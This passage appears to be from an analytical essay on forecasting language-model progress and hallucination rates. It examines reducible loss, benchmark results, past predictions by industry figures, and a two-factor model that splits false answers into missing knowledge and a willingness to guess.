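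### What the last hundredths of a nat are worth

A common argument is that a leading model's abilities can still grow considerably even if only a few percent of its loss is reducible. Models learn spelling, grammar and common facts first, the argument goes, so the last few hundredths of a nat come from the hardest reasoning.

A small drop in average loss can accompany a large gain in capability. Suppose one token in every thousand is a decisive step in an argument, and a model raises its probability for the right token at these steps from 50% to 99%. The loss on each decisive token falls by 0.68 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0007 nats per token. If a proof needs 20 such steps and the model can't correct a mistake, its chance of getting them all right rises from about one in a million to 82%. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier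 still has 0.057 nats per token of reducible loss, about 80 times the improvement in this example.

Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate small pictures and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification error kept falling with model size, along a power law, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost levelled off. So when a model is close to the lowest achievable loss on its training task, making it larger can still improve it a good deal on another task that uses what it has learned.

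Neither the arithmetic nor the images show that the last part of the loss on text comes mainly from weak reasoning. A model could lower its average loss by the same 0.0007 nats by learning how a few thousand websites format their page footers. Some of the remaining loss comes from missing facts, as the example of the ten unknown dates showed. We therefore can't reliably infer from a small reducible share that ability is about to level off, or from a further fall in loss that any particular ability has improved.

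### Gains that pretraining loss misses

After pretraining, developers usually train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Many models also learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The pretraining loss reflects neither change. A model has the same parameters, and so the same loss on a given text, whether it reasons for ten thousand tokens or answers at once. The entropy of text doesn't limit the gains from these changes either, because when a maths problem has only one right answer, the entropy of that answer is zero.

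Results in *Hinted Scaling Laws* suggest how large these gains can be. On 60 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 13%. Its successor Qwen3, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, scored 75% at the same size. The smallest Qwen3 model matched Qwen2.5's 13% with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth as many. Qwen3's pretraining was also different, so the later training doesn't account for all of the improvement.

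This later training also makes compute a worse guide to ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* points out that later training introduces enormous variability, so two teams using the same amount of compute can end up with very different models.

Loss also works badly for comparing finished models. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models from different families by their loss on worked solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true order and 0 is chance, the loss ranking scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models were hard to rank because their accuracies lay within one or two percentage points of each other. Even so, giving each model one attempt per problem, with part of the solution shown, typically ranked them better, with a median score of 0.48 on both benchmarks.

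The largest recent gains have come on tasks where a computer or an answer key can check the result. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on new web text is only 9% lower than DeepSeek-V3's. The GPT and DeepSeek models come from different companies, and outsiders can't tell how much of the rise on FrontierMath came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better pretraining. But a forecaster who had only a loss curve in 2025, even an accurate one, would have had little reason to expect that rise.

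## How hallucination has been forecast and how it could be

Most predictions about hallucination have included a date but no measure to check on that date, so they are hard to score. A few were specific enough to be proven wrong.

### Dates from 2023

In June 2023 Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who used language models to invent recipes, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about made-up ingredients. Altman replied that hallucination would be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years. "But at that point we won't still talk about these," he added, as O'Brien (2023) reports in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*

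In 2025, about when the two years ended, Altman said on OpenAI's podcast that ChatGPT "should be the tech that you don't trust that much", according to NDTV. People were still talking about the problem in May 2026, when Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) quoted Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who was not reassured by hallucinations becoming rarer. So the second half of Altman's prediction was wrong, and the first half is too vague to score.

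Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted in the same month that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz writes in *AI gets accurate* that Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises AI companies, offered to bet $25,000 against the prediction and then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" still allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

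A limit of 20% is specific, but it means little without a set of questions to measure it on. GPT-5 got 49% of the hard questions in AA-Omniscience wrong in November 2025. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and both Gemini 4 models were under 20% on a revised version. On summaries of supplied documents, the best models were below 1% by early 2025. Suleyman's forecast therefore came true on time, a year late or not at all, depending on the task and the model.

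The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable", a forecast nobody can score either. She also predicted that the remaining errors would probably fall in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice them. That prediction has held up well, since even the strongest models recall obscure facts much less reliably than well-known ones. Her claim that models are right only "by chance" has not held up well, since about 96% of the answers Gemini 4 Argon gives on AA-Omniscience are correct.

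### Straight lines to zero

In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, usability expert Jakob Nielsen took hallucination rates from a public leaderboard in 2025, fitted two straight lines and extrapolated them to zero. Across 72 models with known release dates, the rate fell by 3 percentage points a year, and the line would reach zero in February 2027. Across 62 models of known size, the rate fell by 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the line would reach zero at about 10 trillion parameters.

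Nielsen warned that such a line is not a true predictor. He did not expect the rate to be exactly zero, but he thought hallucinations would probably be insignificant in most domains by 2027.

A straight line is the wrong shape for a falling rate because it eventually goes below zero. This one gives −3% for February 2028. Suppose a rate falls from 6% to 3% in a year. A straight line reaches zero a year later, while a curve that halves every year gives 1.5%, then 0.75%, and never reaches zero. We can't tell the line from the curve with two measurements, and 72 may not be much better when the models are as varied as Nielsen's.

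The size line predicts a hallucination rate of 2.4% for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro is that size, and its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 94%. The two rates measure different things, so the gap doesn't refute Nielsen. For the leaderboard, each model summarises documents, and its rate is the share of summaries that the source document doesn't support. AA-Omniscience tests how well models recall obscure facts from memory.

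Scores on Google's FACTS benchmark, which Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports, show how much the task matters:

| Model | Using a supplied document | Recall from memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude by 46 points on recall but by only 7 when a document is supplied, so a trend in one score would be a poor forecast of another. A model can lose points on recall questions by declining to answer as well as by answering incorrectly, so Gemini's overall score of 68.8% does not necessarily mean that it gets facts wrong about a third of the time, as Hacks/Hackers concludes.

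The denominators differ too. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its error rate is 20% of all questions, 25% of the questions it answered, and 50% of the questions it did not answer correctly. AA-Omniscience uses the last measure. If the model's successor correctly answers the 20 declined questions, that figure rises to 100%, although the number of wrong answers stays the same.

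Revising a benchmark can also change a model's measured hallucination rate. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, the main scores fell by 2 points on average, and Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate dropped from 15% to 4%. The model had not changed, so a trend line combining results from both versions would show a false improvement.

Some published figures are probably mistakes. One edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed a 0% hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus. But when the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked that model first with a score only slightly above zero, which means it gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

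### Scaling exponents as a forecast of reliability

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, predicted that scaling would never make language models reliable enough for science with a reasonable amount of resources. They used Kaplan's pure power laws, treated loss as a measure of error, and chose a generous exponent of 0.1. With that exponent, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. A simulation based on random sampling has an exponent of one half, so it needs 100 times the resources for the same reduction.

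They measured no factual errors. They acknowledged that loss is only a "pseudo-metric" and that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm. But they expected this difference between loss and error to disappear in quantitative science and maths.

Results in maths since Coveney and Succi's paper appeared in July 2025 suggest otherwise. Between that month and September 2026, the lowest failure rate on FrontierMath's Tier 4 fell about fortyfold, though the later test used a revised version. With an exponent of 0.1, that reduction would have taken 10^16 times the resources. Coveney and Succi explicitly left reasoning models out of their analysis, so the results don't cleanly refute it, but they do mean that its exponents are a poor guide to the models scientists now use.

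Critics objected that the loss has a positive floor, so its slow fall isn't evidence of slow progress. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that a floor doesn't strengthen the case for scaling, because it makes the overall loss fall even more slowly. They are right about the loss, but it doesn't follow that the floor makes errors fall more slowly too.

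Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, the floor is 1.8, and the reducible part has an exponent of one third, the value Succi and colleagues use for Hoffmann's law. Eight times the resources would halve the reducible loss, from 0.2 to 0.1. The total would fall by only 5%, so a power law fitted to the total without a floor would have an exponent of about 0.025. No amount of resources could halve the total, because it can't fall below 1.8, but that fit would predict that about a trillion times the resources would be enough. The floor includes harmless choices of wording, so a model whose loss stays above it is not necessarily making mistakes.

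Succi and colleagues also cite a theory in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. They put d at about 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. Hoffmann's fitted exponent for model size, 0.34, implies a d of about 12, and Kaplan's, 0.075, implies a d of about 53. The implied d therefore depends on whether the fitted curve includes a floor, as Hoffmann's does and Kaplan's does not.

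### False answers as a product of two shares

A more useful forecast separates what a model knows from what it does when it doesn't know:

false answers = (share not known) × (share of those on which the model answers anyway)

The share not known is 100% minus accuracy. The other factor, the answering rate, is what AA-Omniscience calls the hallucination rate.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 55%, and its answering rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. At an answering rate of 59%, like GPT-6.2 Astra's, it answers 0.45 × 0.59, or about 27%, of all questions falsely. At Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4%, it answers about 2% falsely. Raising accuracy to 65% while the answering rate stays at 59% still leaves 21% false answers. Getting below 5% would take an accuracy of nearly 92% if the answering rate stayed at 59%, or an answering rate of 11%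 if accuracy stayed at 55%.

The formula is true by definition, so it becomes a forecast only when someone predicts both factors, and they are not fully independent. In the example, raising accuracy by 10 points leaves 21% false answers only if the new correct answers replace wrong guesses and abstentions in proportion to how common each was. False answers would fall to 17% if the new correct answers replaced only wrong guesses, and would stay at 27% if they replaced only abstentions.

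"Known" is also imprecise here, because it includes lucky guesses and excludes facts that the model has stored but can't recall.

### How predictable each factor is

The share of facts a model doesn't know depends on its size, how often the facts appear in its training text, and whether it can look things up. Smith and colleagues' formula for recalling references covers size and frequency, and Li found that accuracy rose about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Accuracy has recently risen faster than size alone would suggest. The best accuracy on the original version of AA-Omniscience was 39% at launch. It was 56% in a later edition of the leaderboard, 57% in the Artificial Analysis edition that included GPT-5.5, and 67% in the one from September 2026. At Li's rate, that 28-point gain would require models about 56 times larger, which is unlikely in ten months.

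The gains were also uneven, at 17 points, then 1, then 10. Knowledge still lags behind reasoning. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on reasoning but only 58% and 50% on knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis. A fair forecast is perhaps that the best models at the end of 2028 will answer 75% to 95% of the current AA-Omniscience questions correctly from memory.

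Web search should lower the share of questions that a model lacks the information to answer, but by an uncertain amount. HalluHard is a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more from a simulated user. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave incorrect information on it in nearly a third of cases, even with web search.

The answering rate is much harder to predict, because it depends on how companies train and score their models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that larger models tend to be less uncertain, and interprets this as better calibration. But a model can be more certain without being right more often, and on AA-Omniscience the answering rate did not fall consistently with size. The answering rate also depends heavily on instructions. In the SimpleQA experiment, telling GPT-5-mini to guess when unsure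 raised its answering rate from 25% to 98%.

Forecasting this factor therefore largely means forecasting what a few companies will decide. Crovitz expected business customers to push them towards accuracy. Klein told Axios that developers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction and helpfulness, none of which is the same as truth. Some tests have become stricter. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

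For a leading model at the end of 2028, an honest range for the answering rate is about 5% to 60%, nearly as wide as today's spread. The table shows the share of all questions that a model would answer falsely:

| Accuracy | Answering rate 5% | Answering rate 30% | Answering rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 85% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% |

The highest figure is 60 times the lowest, with a factor of 5 coming from uncertainty about knowledge and a factor of 12 from uncertainty about answering. Both ranges are rough judgements and apply to a fixed set of questions. People may well ask better models harder questions, and would then notice less improvement.

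### What a different floor would change

Changing the estimate of E does not directly change either factor. If the floor on new web text is 0.375 bits per byte instead of 0.458, the reducible share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss rises from 5% to 22%, but the facts the model has learned and the questions on which it guesses stay the same.

E could matter indirectly, because a lower floor leaves more room for larger models to improve. But curves with different floors can predict nearly the same loss for the next training run, and average loss is a poor guide to how many facts a model knows. If anything, we can use missing facts to infer something about loss, since a model that lacks facts it could have learned from more text can't have reached the floor on text that mentions them.

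In the two-factor forecast, the reliability ceiling that Majumdar describes is part of the share not known. When the prompt leaves out a fact the model can't otherwise know, such as a sister's birthday, the model can avoid a false answer only by declining to answer, which lowers the answering rate. E doesn't measure this ceiling either, because it is an average over ordinary text and doesn't show which questions users leave underspecified.

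### What to watch until the end of 2028

Several observations would test whether the two factors change separately and whether the explanations for each are right. All of them require keeping the questions and instructions fixed.

| Observation | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering rates of the most accurate models | They stay far apart, or drop suddenly after a change in training | They fall steadily as accuracy rises, whoever trains the model |
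| References on rare topics, without search | Models with a few trillion parameters still make many errors | Such a model does as well on rare topics as on common ones |
| A new record for loss on unseen web text | The answering rate shows no consistent change | Models with lower loss reliably guess less |
| More benchmarks that penalise false answers | Answering rates fall within a model generation or two | Leading models still guess on most questions they can't answer |

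The last row tests whether scoring drives guessing. If it doesn't, the formula would still hold, but forecasters would need another way to predict the answering rate.

Prediction markets could help if their questions were more precise. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, at one point gave an 8% chance to *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* and a 40% chance to *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*. In both cases, the person who wrote the question decides what counts as fixed. A better question would be whether, in December 2028, the three most accurate models will each give false answers to fewer than 5% of the current AA-Omniscience questions. A model that answers 85% of the questions correctly would have to give false answers to fewer than a third of the rest.
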